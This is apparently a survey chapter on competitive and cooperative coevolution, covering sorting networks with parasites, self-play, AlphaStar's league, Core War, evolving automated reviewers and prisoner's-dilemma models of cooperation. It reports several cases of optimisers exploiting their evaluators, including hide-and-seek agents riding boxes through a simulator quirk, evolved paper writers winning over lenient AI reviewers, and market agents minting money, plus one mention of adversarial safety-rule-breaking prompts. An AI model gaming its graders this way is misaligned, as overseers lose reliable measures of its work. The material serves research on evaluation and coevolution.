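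A network that can sort every list of zeros and ones can sort any list, so a network for three numbers needs only eight tests. Without its last step, the three-number network still sorts seven of the eight lists and fails only on 1, 1, 0. An evaluator that draws tests at random will usually miss the fault.

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, encountered this problem when evolving networks to sort sixteen numbers. He evolved 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations and scored each by the share of sample lists it sorted correctly. After a few generations, almost every network passed most of the tests. The population also tended to settle on a few decent designs that could improve only by first getting worse. The best network had 65 steps.

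Hillis then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and its fitness was the number of lists that the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. Lists like 1, 1, 0 therefore spread. When many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it scored well, so no imperfect design could stay common for long. Testing also took less computation, because a few hard lists could replace many easy ones. The best network evolved with parasites had 61 steps, one more than the best known network.

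Hillis started every network with the 32 steps that open most of the best human designs, so evolution mainly had to find the rest. He also reports the best network from each method instead of an average over many runs. But he writes that the runs with parasites were consistently faster and better, and did not get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations.

### Creatures and parasites

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures for contests in a simulated physical world. Their genes described both a body of jointed blocks and the control system that moved it. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to get control of it. If they finished at distances d₁ and d₂ from the cube, the first creature's fitness was

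f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

When a creature was one unit from the cube and its rival was three units away, the creature scored 1.5 and the rival scored 0.5. The two scores always added up to 2, so a creature could raise its score only by lowering its rival's.

Some creatures fell onto the cube or walked to it. Others shoved the opponent aside, covered the cube with their bodies, or batted it sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. In some runs the lead switched between species many times as each found a way to beat the other's latest strategy. Most creatures, though, made the same movements whatever their opponent did. Sims had to judge by eye which runs were the most interesting, because a score that only compares two rivals cannot show whether both are getting better.

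In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) found a way to measure progress. They used Avida, an artificial-life system in which small programs copy themselves. Each host program had to perform at least one of nine logic functions to obtain the resources for copying itself. The simplest functions take one NAND, an elementary logic operation, while the hardest, EQU, takes five and needs nearly twenty instructions that work together. Hard functions earned no more resources than easy ones. Parasites could infect any host that shared a function with them, and then took 80 per cent of its computing time.

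EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. An obvious explanation is that hosts had to change functions to escape. Switching back and forth between two easy functions would not have worked, because many parasites could perform four or five functions, including ones that hosts had given up. The functions that hosts had not yet tried were mostly harder, so escaping usually meant evolving a harder one.

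Several controls support this explanation. In one, Zaman and colleagues kept only one host and one parasite at each step, which removed the parasites' collective memory of old hosts. The hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. In two others, hosts faced either a fixed mixture of evolved parasites or a replay of how the parasites had changed in an earlier run. These hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond to them.

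Competition also made mutation more likely to produce useful variants. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another in a single step were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. Lineages that could switch quickly were more likely to survive, so selection favoured them without foresight.

Populations can also evolve EQU without parasites. In an earlier Avida experiment, the designers gave larger rewards for harder functions, and 23 of 50 populations evolved it. Parasites made such graded rewards unnecessary, but they did not push complexity up indefinitely. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts that could already perform EQU, average complexity fell to about the same level as in the runs that had started with the simplest function.

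### Self-play

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. Programs trained this way have reached superhuman strength at backgammon, chess and Go. Most of them learn by gradient training rather than selection among variants, but the opponent serves the same purpose as Hillis's parasites.

The best-known demonstration outside board games came from OpenAI. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated yard with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders earned 1 point at each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Seekers had to stand still for the first 40 per cent of each game. No agent earned anything for touching an object. Six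 stages of behaviour followed:

1. Seekers learnt to chase, and hiders learnt to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the yard and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in all, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
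6. Hiders then locked every box before they built.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Box riding was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves while standing on the box they held. The sequence of stages also depended on conditions the designers set. Fewer stages appeared when the yard's layout varied less, and training failed when the batches of experience were much smaller.

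Hundreds of millions of games had made the agents good at hide-and-seek. To see whether they had also learnt anything more widely useful, Baker and colleagues retrained them on tests of memory, navigation and construction in the same simulated world. On several tests, the agents learnt faster or reached higher final scores than untrained agents or agents whose earlier training had rewarded exploration. The differences were "not drastic", which the researchers attributed to skills too entangled for further training to separate easily.

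Researchers have since applied self-play to language models. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many systems in which one model writes prompts meant to make a second model break its safety rules, and the second learns to refuse them. In other systems, one model invents tasks and another solves them. These contests can fail in the same ways as the older ones.

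### Cycling and forgetting

Suppose strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If a training program starts with A and searches only for a strategy that beats the latest champion, it finds C, then B, then A again. It returns to A after three rounds even though each new champion beat the one before.

The usual remedy is to keep an archive of past opponents. Suppose each candidate plays A, B and C, scoring one point for a win, half a point for a draw and none for a loss. A strategy draws against itself.

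| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

The old strategies now tie, so cycling through them gives no advantage. A new strategy, D, beats two of them and so scores higher than they do. If C had been the only opponent, D would have scored nothing and selection would have discarded it. The Avida parasites that could still infect old kinds of host had much the same effect as an archive, though nobody had designed them to.

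Even without a cycle, an agent can lose a skill that no current opponent tests. In another set of Avida runs, Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through. These hosts ended up with much simpler functions than hosts that kept their parasites, but more complex ones than hosts that had never met any. An archive helps here too, because old opponents keep testing old skills. Zong and colleagues describe a similar remedy for language models, which is to replay previously successful attacks during training.

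DeepMind built the most elaborate archive of this kind for AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes a league with three kinds of agent. Agents of all three kinds periodically added frozen copies of themselves as permanent opponents. Main agents trained against themselves and all the frozen players. Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, so they could concentrate on a single weakness without needing general skill. League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the frozen players. After adding a copy, an exploiter could go back to its starting point and look for a different weakness.

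Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. Every agent in the league had first learnt to imitate human games, so competition alone did not produce this skill.

### When one side always wins

A contest gives selection useful information only while its result is uncertain. If every sorting network fails all its test lists, they all score zero, and selection cannot distinguish a nearly correct network from a useless one. Researchers call this disengagement. It may have happened in one of Sims's runs, where one species soon evolved a way to control the cube and the other never evolved an effective counter.

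*Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) bases its remedy on natural parasites, many of which do their hosts little harm. It gives the highest fitness to parasites that defeat many, but not all, of their opponents. For instance, if fitness peaks when a parasite wins three contests in four, hosts win the other quarter, and selection can favour the hosts that won. The method gave good results in a simple model, and tests on sorting networks suggested that it can also help with practical problems.

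Piao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher*, apply a similar rule to language models. A proposer invents research questions, a solver searches the web and writes reports on them, and a judge marks the reports. For a single pass-or-fail criterion, the proposer's reward is

r = I × (1 − s)

where s is the share of the solver's reports that pass, and I is 1 if at least one passes and 0 otherwise. If two of eight reports pass, the proposer earns 0.75. It earns nothing if all eight pass or if all eight fail, so its best strategy is to ask questions that the solver can only just answer.

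During training, the solver's scores on invented questions stayed level while its scores on existing ones rose, which would be expected if the invented questions got harder as the solver improved. The trained model, with 8 billion weights, outperformed the strongest open models of up to 32 billion weights on three benchmarks of long reports. However, the training relied on outside help, since half of each batch came from an existing set of questions and the judge was a fixed model that could change its marking criteria but not its weights.

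### Skill against familiar rivals

An agent may beat every opponent it has trained with and still lose to a new one. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The computer's memory is a ring of typically 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and any warrior can overwrite any cell. A warrior wins by making its opponents run an instruction that stops them. Some warriors scatter such instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and some search for opponents before attacking.

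A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the first warriors and then mutated them. In a battle between N warriors, the program spreads N points evenly over the battle's duration and divides each moment's points among the survivors. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. Within each round of evolution, the search also keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, much as the search for walking robots kept the best robot of each body type.

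Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by humans. For 96.3 per cent of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior could beat or tie with them, but a single evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 27.9 per cent on average. Evolution still helped a great deal, since a warrior that the language model wrote without it beat only 1.7 per cent.

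In the main experiment, each round evolved a new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran this from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. The share of these that a champion could beat or tie with rose over the rounds, even when the search used only the latest champion as an opponent. They highlighted one of the best warriors, which beat 80 per cent of the human-written ones.

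A longer memory mainly reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted the sets of three champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. They found 77 per cent fewer when each round used up to ten earlier champions instead of one. But as the archive of champions grows, each new one makes up a smaller part of it, so the test changes less from round to round and the arms race slows down.

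Champions evolved from different starting programs also came to behave more alike, though their code did not become more similar. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. This convergence suggests that the contest favors some general way of fighting. But the effect was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs.

### An evaluator that evolves

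In Core War, the simulator determines which warrior survives. Scientific papers have no equivalent test, and a language model used as the judge may be too lenient or easy to fool. Iacob and colleagues therefore let the evaluator evolve along with the agent it judges. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of self-editing agents and chooses parents by the success of their whole families. Each entry in the archive contains both an agent that does the task, such as a writer of papers, and an evaluator, such as a reviewer.

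1. The program freezes one evaluator, which grades every task agent for a whole stretch of the search, called an epoch. Scores within an epoch are therefore comparable.
2. The search goes on editing agents and evaluators. It tests new evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For reviewers, the anchor consists of real papers with the decisions to accept or reject them. For evaluators of code, it includes changes to software that are known to have passed or failed tests.
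3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the frozen one only if it has a higher score. In the basic version, this score depends on the anchor alone.
4. After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the others, such as results from running code.
5. The next epoch begins. Possible replacement dates come after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations, so re-marking old work never takes more than about twice the search's total number of evaluations.

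Step 3 compares evaluators using a cautious estimate of their accuracy, so that one cannot win through a few lucky answers. For an evaluator with S right answers and F wrong ones, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F. Under a standard statistical model, the evaluator's true accuracy has a 95 per cent probability of exceeding this value. An old evaluator with 40 right answers out of 50 gets 0.69, while a challenger with 9 out of 10 gets 0.64, so the old one stays.

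On DeepSWE, the programming benchmark, the system's best agent solved 82.1 per cent of the held-out tasks at low reasoning effort, against 75.0 per cent for the best agent from a search with no evolving reviewer. There were only 28 tasks, of which the two agents solved 23 and 21. On Polyglot, with 166 held-out tasks, the scores were 71.7 and 69.9 per cent, a difference of three tasks.

It is also doubtful that the evolving reviewer's judgement produced the lead on DeepSWE. All but the last of the promoted reviewers that Iacob and colleagues examined accepted more than 80 per cent of the code changes that failed the tests, and the best programming agent appeared long before the last reviewer took over. That reviewer accepted 21 per cent of the failing changes but only 35 per cent of the passing ones. Evolving the reviewer may still have helped indirectly, because most of the successful edits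 changed code that the reviewer shared with the programming agent.

The results for scientific papers show a larger effect. Four automated reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer.

| Papers accepted (%) | Writer from search with a fixed reviewer | Writer from search with evolving reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with a human-written prompt | 1 | 5 |
| Reviewer published with *Hyperagents* | 12 | 40 |
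| Reviewer evolved in the fixed-reviewer search | 64 | 86 |
| Reviewer evolved in the new system | 10 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 40.5 |

The new system's writer, at 40.5 per cent, took about five times as much computation to find as the one at 21.8 per cent. With nearly equal computation, the new system still found a writer that reached 38.8 per cent. The gain does not depend on the system's own reviewer. Without that reviewer, the averages are 43.7 per cent for the new system's writer and 25.7 per cent for the other. These results are good evidence that the new writer is better at satisfying automated reviewers, including ones it did not evolve with. They do not show whether its papers are better science, because no human read them and the four reviewers' judgements of the same work differ enormously.

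In a smaller experiment with a different language model, Iacob and colleagues kept the reviewer fixed. By the end, it accepted all 75 of the writer's test papers, so its verdicts could no longer guide the search. The contest continued when reviewers could change.

Good performance on the anchor did not protect a reviewer from being fooled. The most accurate reviewer of human papers, with 88 per cent of decisions right, came from the search with a fixed evaluator. It accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues responded by adding direct competition. After each replacement, they collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them:

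Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

Here p₊ is the share of good anchor papers that a reviewer accepts, p₋ is the share of bad anchor papers that it rejects, and r is the share of the collected AI-written papers that it rejects. The reviewer that won under this rule accepted about 30 per cent each of human-written and AI-written papers, although its accuracy on the human-written papers was only 80 per cent.

The formula also shows why competition alone would not be enough. If only r counted, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, and the writer would learn nothing from it. With the anchor terms included, a reviewer that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0.5, while a perfect reviewer would score 1. A contest between a writer and a reviewer can reward any behavior that wins, so something outside the contest has to tie winning to quality, such as the rules of the game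 in Core War or the past human decisions used here.

The anchor also limits how far the evaluators can improve. If comparisons are exact and only the anchor counts, each new evaluator must get at least one more example right than the one before, so an anchor of 100 equally weighted examples allows at most 100 replacements. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is biased, and that a good anchor confines them to its own standard. Adding the old reviewer's mistakes to the test provides more examples for comparing reviewers, but it also changes the test between epochs, so a rising score no longer guarantees that the reviewer has become more accurate.

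## Cooperation among agents that compete to reproduce

Sims's creatures and the warriors of Core War could gain only at a rival's expense. In many other encounters, two agents that help each other may both do better than two that don't. But an agent that accepts help without giving any does better still, so selection can eliminate the helpers even though everyone ends up worse off.

### The prisoner's dilemma

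Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. In its simplest version, each of two players can give up an amount c so that the other gains a larger amount b. Cooperators do this and defectors don't. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| Payoff to | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2 | −1 |
| Defector | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors earn nothing while two cooperators earn 2 each.

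Suppose a share x of the population cooperates and players meet at random. A cooperator earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x), so cooperators die out from any mixed start and the average payoff, 2x, falls to zero. Cooperators have no advantage when rare, unlike doves in the hawk–dove game, where that advantage lets both types survive.

This result assumes that players meet at random and never meet again. Cooperation can survive if either assumption fails, because a cooperator's help is then more likely to go to other cooperators.

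### Relatives, neighbours and groups

Suppose that a player meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The average payoffs are then:

cooperator: r(b − c) + (1 − r)(bx − c)

defector: (1 − r)bx

Subtracting the second from the first gives rb − c, so cooperators spread when rb > c, however rare they are. If b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed one third.

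The biologist William Hamilton published this rule in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. In his version, r is relatedness, which measures how much more likely two animals are to share a gene than random members of the population. It is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for first cousins, so a gene for helping siblings spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost, and a gene for helping cousins spreads if it is more than eight times the cost.

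Assortment, the tendency of similar individuals to meet, does not require animals to recognise their kin. If offspring settle near their parents, neighbours will usually be similar. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a grid who played against their neighbours and then copied whichever neighbour had scored highest. Clusters of cooperators survived, although the players had no memory. But neighbours also compete for space, so a neighbour who receives help may crowd out the helper's own offspring. Peter Taylor showed in the same year that in a simple model this competition exactly cancels the advantage of living among relatives.

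Groups can have the same effect. Suppose one group of ten has nine cooperators and another has only one. Each cooperator gives up 1 to provide a benefit of 3, divided equally among the other nine members of its group. In the first group, cooperators get a net 1.67 and the defector gets 3. In the second, the cooperator loses 1 and each defector gets 0.33. Defectors do better in both groups, but across the whole population cooperators average 1.4 and defectors 0.6, because most cooperators are grouped with other cooperators. This advantage lasts only if new groups keep forming, since defectors become more common within each existing group.

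### Repeated meetings

If players meet again, a cooperator can stop helping a partner who doesn't return the favour. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

Let w be the probability that a match continues for another round. A match then lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so two tit-for-tat players earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A defector who meets tit for tat earns b once and nothing afterwards. Defectors therefore cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players when

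(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

If helping gives the other player b = 3 points and takes c = 1 from the helper, tit for tat can resist defectors only when the chance of another round, w, exceeds one third. At w = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn an average of 20 points each, while a defector earns 3 against a tit-for-tat player. But a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 point in every match, so tit for tat spreads only once it makes up more than one eighteenth of the population. A cluster of relatives or neighbours could provide that start.

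Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won against 13 others and a program that moved at random. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, which tit for tat also won. Tit for tat can never outscore its partner in a match, but it won because it scored well with many partners.

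Axelrod then simulated further rounds in which each program's share of the population depended on its score. One program that exploited weak opponents grew at first but declined after its victims disappeared. But mistakes are a serious problem for tit for tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other until another accident stops them.

Tit for tat keeps the two players' scores nearly equal, but a stable arrangement can be very unfair. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that extort their partners. For Axelrod's payoffs, one of these strategies cooperates with the following probabilities.

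| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long match, the extortioner's average gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times its partner's, whatever the partner does. The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 points per round while the extortioner gets 3.73. An agent that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score can end up doing this. Two extortioners soon get stuck in mutual defection and earn 1 each, so the strategy does badly once it is common and needs more compliant partners to do well.

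### Problem-solvers made of selfish parts

To form an intelligent system, agents have to keep cooperating, but they also have to solve a problem together, and the system has to reward those that helped. Rewarding the right agents is difficult when the reward arrives only at the end of a long series of actions.

John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms, tried to solve this with classifier systems. These contain many if-then rules that read messages from a shared list and post new ones. Each rule has a numerical strength, and rules that match the current messages bid some of it for the right to act. The winners pass their bids to the rules that acted before them, which Holland called the bucket brigade. A rule can therefore gain strength by helping a later rule succeed, even if it doesn't receive the final reward itself. A genetic algorithm then breeds new rules from the strongest ones.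 In the early 1980s David Goldberg used a classifier system to operate a simulated gas pipeline and detect leaks.

In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) write that classifier systems never linked rules into long chains that solved interesting problems. They blame free-riding. Many rules are active at once and usually share the reward, so a rule can profit just by being active when the reward arrives. Suppose four useful rules share a reward of 10 equally. If a fifth rule joins them and reduces the reward to 9, it still collects 1.8.

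To prevent this, Baum and Durdanovic built an artificial economy called Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Each agent is a small program with some money. Agents bid for control of the whole problem. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward plus the next winner's bid. In this example, the reward is 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
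| First | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Second | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Third | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, and agents that lose their starting capital disappear. Every agent pays a small tax on the instructions it runs. Three principles are meant to stop free-riding: everything belongs to some agent, no agent has to accept a deal, and one agent's payment is always another's income. If agents make only profitable deals, a newcomer can then earn money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the problem.

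The economy learnt to rearrange coloured blocks to match a target stack, using only three stacks. It solved almost all random problems with targets 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed at most eight blocks high. Some versions used a handwritten function that counted correctly placed blocks. The economy could also unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and solved 15 puzzles from the commercial game Rush Hour.

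Breaking the economic rules ruined these results. When Baum and Durdanovic let agents create money, the agents learnt to do so and ignored the hard problems. When money leaked out too fast, the population collapsed into essentially random programs. In another test, each agent's chance of winning was proportional to its bid, so an owner could lose control to a lower bidder. Under that rule, the system never solved problems of more than six blocks.

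These experiments support the three principles but do not prove that selfish bidding leads to the best overall solution. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that nobody had proved this for the earlier bidding schemes. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), there is such a proof for a later design that uses Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The proof covers an equilibrium in which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour, but an evolving population may never reach such an equilibrium.

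Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt the Hayek machine with language-model agents. The agents all use the same model but differ in their written instructions, fixed bids and wealth. A new agent bids slightly more than its rivals, which guarantees it one trial. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, a population of planners, executors and verifiers based on Llama 3.1 improved from 15.9 per cent to an average of 43.9 per cent, and to 57.0 per cent in the best run. A single agent without their restrictions scored 51.9 per cent, so the market made weak agents much better but did not usually beat the single agent. On questions about company finances, the market scored 60 per cent, compared with 45 for a single agent and 50 for a group of agents that debated the answers.

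In 1994 Mitchell Potter and Kenneth De Jong proposed cooperative coevolution, a method that works without money. It divides a solution into parts and evolves a separate population for each. To score a candidate part, the program combines it with the current best part from every other population and measures how well the complete solution performs. Candidates for the same role are tested with the same other parts, so one that contributes little cannot outscore a useful one by being combined with better parts.

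The method minimised several functions of many variables better than an ordinary genetic algorithm did. It did worse on a function whose low points lie in a curved valley, where improving one variable requires changing another at the same time. Potter and De Jong later used the method to build neural networks, adding a population when progress stalled and removing populations that contributed too little.

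Cooperative coevolution can still give credit to the wrong part. Suppose each of two roles has two candidates, and the teams score as follows.

| Team score | With B1 | With B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 0 |
| A2 | 6 | 6 |

A1 and B1 make the best team. But if B2 currently represents its population, A1 scores nothing and A2 wins. Testing each candidate with both partners doesn't help here, since A1 averages 5 and A2 averages 6. Selection favours the part that works adequately with any partner, and the best team may never form.

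### Tapes Together Strong

The builders of these systems decided how agents reproduce and what they own. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, studied whether cooperation could appear among programs that also had to evolve their own way of reproducing. They started with 16,384 programs, each consisting of 32 random bytes of machine code for a modified Z80, a processor from the 1970s. The simulation repeated these steps for millions of rounds:

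1. Every program receives 24 units of energy. It keeps what it doesn't use, up to a limit of 255.
2. The simulator pairs the programs, either at random or with neighbours on a grid. It joins each pair into a loop of 64 bytes that both can read and change.
3. Both programs run. Each instruction costs one unit, and a program's chance of executing the next one equals its share of the pair's energy.
4. The simulator cuts the loop in half and returns both halves to the population. Random mutations also occur between rounds.

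The instruction set has no command for reproduction, so a program has to evolve code that writes its own bytes over its partner's. A handwritten program can do this in 11 bytes. The STEAL instruction takes energy from the partner, but 20 per cent of it is lost in the transfer.

If copying uses 11 units of energy and a theft takes 16, two programs that don't steal each gain 24 − 11 = 13. Stealing adds 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 to a program's energy and takes 16 from its partner.

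| Energy gained by | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program that doesn't steal | 13 | −3 |
| Program that steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Stealing brings in 12.8 more units of energy whatever the partner does, but two programs that steal from each other each gain less than two that don't. Standard theory predicts that programs that steal will take over when partners are random and have no memory.

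Self-copying programs emerged from the random bytes, but theft stayed rare, even with random partners, partly because heavy theft leaves too little energy for copying. Suppose a thief steals 16 units with each of its 11 writes. Each write uses up 4.2 units of the pair's energy, one for the operation and 3.2 in waste, for a total of 46.2, just under the 48 units that the pair receives. A thief that steals 32 units per write uses up 7.4 each time, so the energy runs out during the seventh write and leaves a jumble of both programs. Jha and colleagues derive a formula that puts the limit at about 16.8 units stolen per write. When they switched off mutation and introduced thieves into a random population, successful theft dropped sharply between 16 and 32 units.

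Starvation cannot be the whole explanation. In another set of runs, Jha and colleagues made STEAL easier to evolve and varied both the amount stolen and the share wasted. Thieves persisted as a minority, averaging between 7.5 and 31.3 per cent of the population depending on the amount stolen, and they still made up 30 per cent when each theft took 64 units. Reducing the waste from 75 to 5 per cent made no clear difference.

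Saved energy also protects programs against thieves, because a program with more energy runs more instructions. In one recorded encounter, a program with 200 units of energy met a thief with 157. After two thefts the thief had more energy, but the victim had already overwritten the start of the thief's code. When the thief jumped back to steal again, it reached an instruction that stopped it, and the victim copied itself over the thief.

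Jha and colleagues used a simpler model to show why the timing of reproduction matters. Each of its 1,000 agents either always cooperates or always defects, and the agent with more energy in an encounter is more likely to win and overwrite its partner. If the winner is determined after the two have played, a defector can use what it has just gained to win, and defectors take over. If energy from earlier encounters determines the winner, cooperators take over, even if the copying happens after the game. When copying happens then, the winning strategy gets both bodies and their energy, including anything a defector has just gained. When the timing rules can also evolve, cooperators take over if mutual defection reduces the agents' energy or leaves it unchanged, and keep a substantial share if it increases their energy.

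The same reasoning applies to the machine-code programs. A program that overwrites its partner leaves a copy of itself in the partner's half, with the energy stored there. If it stole from that half first, it took energy from its own offspring and wasted a fifth of it. According to the payoff table, the two halves gain a total of 26 units without theft and 22.8 with one theft. Not stealing can therefore benefit a program's own lineage, much as helping relatives does under Hamilton's rule.

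Jha and colleagues use "cooperative" in a limited sense, for programs that don't execute STEAL while copying themselves, and they acknowledge that these programs are not harmless. A successful copy still destroys the partner's code. The programs evolved to preserve energy, which their descendants could use, but not each other.

The result also depended on an even supply of energy. When some places on the grid received much more energy than others, populations with random partners stayed simple and had little energy. When programs met only their neighbours, efficient replicators emerged in the rich areas and later spread to the poor ones. Programs that met only their neighbours also became more complex than those with random partners when the energy supply was even.

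In a further experiment, programs had to get most of their energy by doing sums. Each could solve its own problem, adding a constant to its number, or a joint problem, adding its number to its partner's. Each program received 144 units of energy if both solved the joint problem and 120 if both solved their own. If one solved its own problem while the other solved the joint one, the first received 168 and the second 48. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and the populations mostly evolved to solve the joint problem, especially when programs interacted only with neighbours. But success on the joint problem collapsed when programs also had to evolve a way to communicate their numbers to each other.

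Theft did spread widely in one variant, where programs with more than 128 units of energy received no free energy, the program with more energy always ran first, and a new instruction let programs share energy. With thefts fixed at 16 units, theft became common when each program's operations used its own energy. When each operation instead drew energy from the program whose memory it used, sharing became common. Small changes in which program supplies the energy can therefore decide which behaviour evolves.

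### Agents that have to share

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improve separately, so a useful tool in one family may never reach another. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, addressed this by letting agents learn from each other's work. Their system picks two parents at a time from the archive, using the score

performance × √novelty

where novelty measures how much an agent's pattern of solved and failed tasks differs from those of the four agents most like it. An agent with a performance of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.20, while a weaker but more unusual agent with 0.4 and 0.36 scores 0.24. Both parents then receive all the records of the pair, including their past code changes, their logs from failed tasks and the results. Each uses these to write an improved version of itself.

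The best agent evolved by Weng and colleagues' system solved 71.0 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7 per cent for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that evolved the same number of agents. On Polyglot the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 per cent. Their best agent on SWE-bench Verified drew on 17 earlier agents, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best drew on 9. Weng and colleagues also planted bugs in some agents. Those paired with a bug-free agent repaired themselves in 1.4 rounds on average, while those working alone needed five.

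Shared experience helped on these programming benchmarks, but Qi and colleagues found that on open-ended scientific questions the method averaged only 1.8 per cent, against 8.5 per cent for their market. The agents also never face a prisoner's dilemma, because the software shares their records even when this helps a competitor. If agents could hide their records, one that did so while still reading everyone else's might produce more descendants. *Group-Evolving Agents* therefore shows how useful cooperation can be when designers enforce it, but does not show that cooperation would evolve without enforcement.

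### Populations of language models

Many experiments test whether language-model agents cooperate when they meet, but fewer test whether cooperation survives selection, which requires successful agents to pass something on. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that models matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies in a tournament like Axelrod's, which measured how well they played but did not involve evolution. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) also does not include inheritance. It compares models with people in repeated games on networks and finds that groups of models can resemble groups of people in overall behaviour without matching their individual choices.

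Selection can reverse a trend seen when agents only interact. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five models taken together cooperated more as the payoffs grew, but in a simulated population where successful rules spread by imitation, larger payoffs led to more defection.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, included inheritance. Twelve agents played a donor game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No pair met twice, but donors could see how the recipient had recently treated someone else. After each game the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations.

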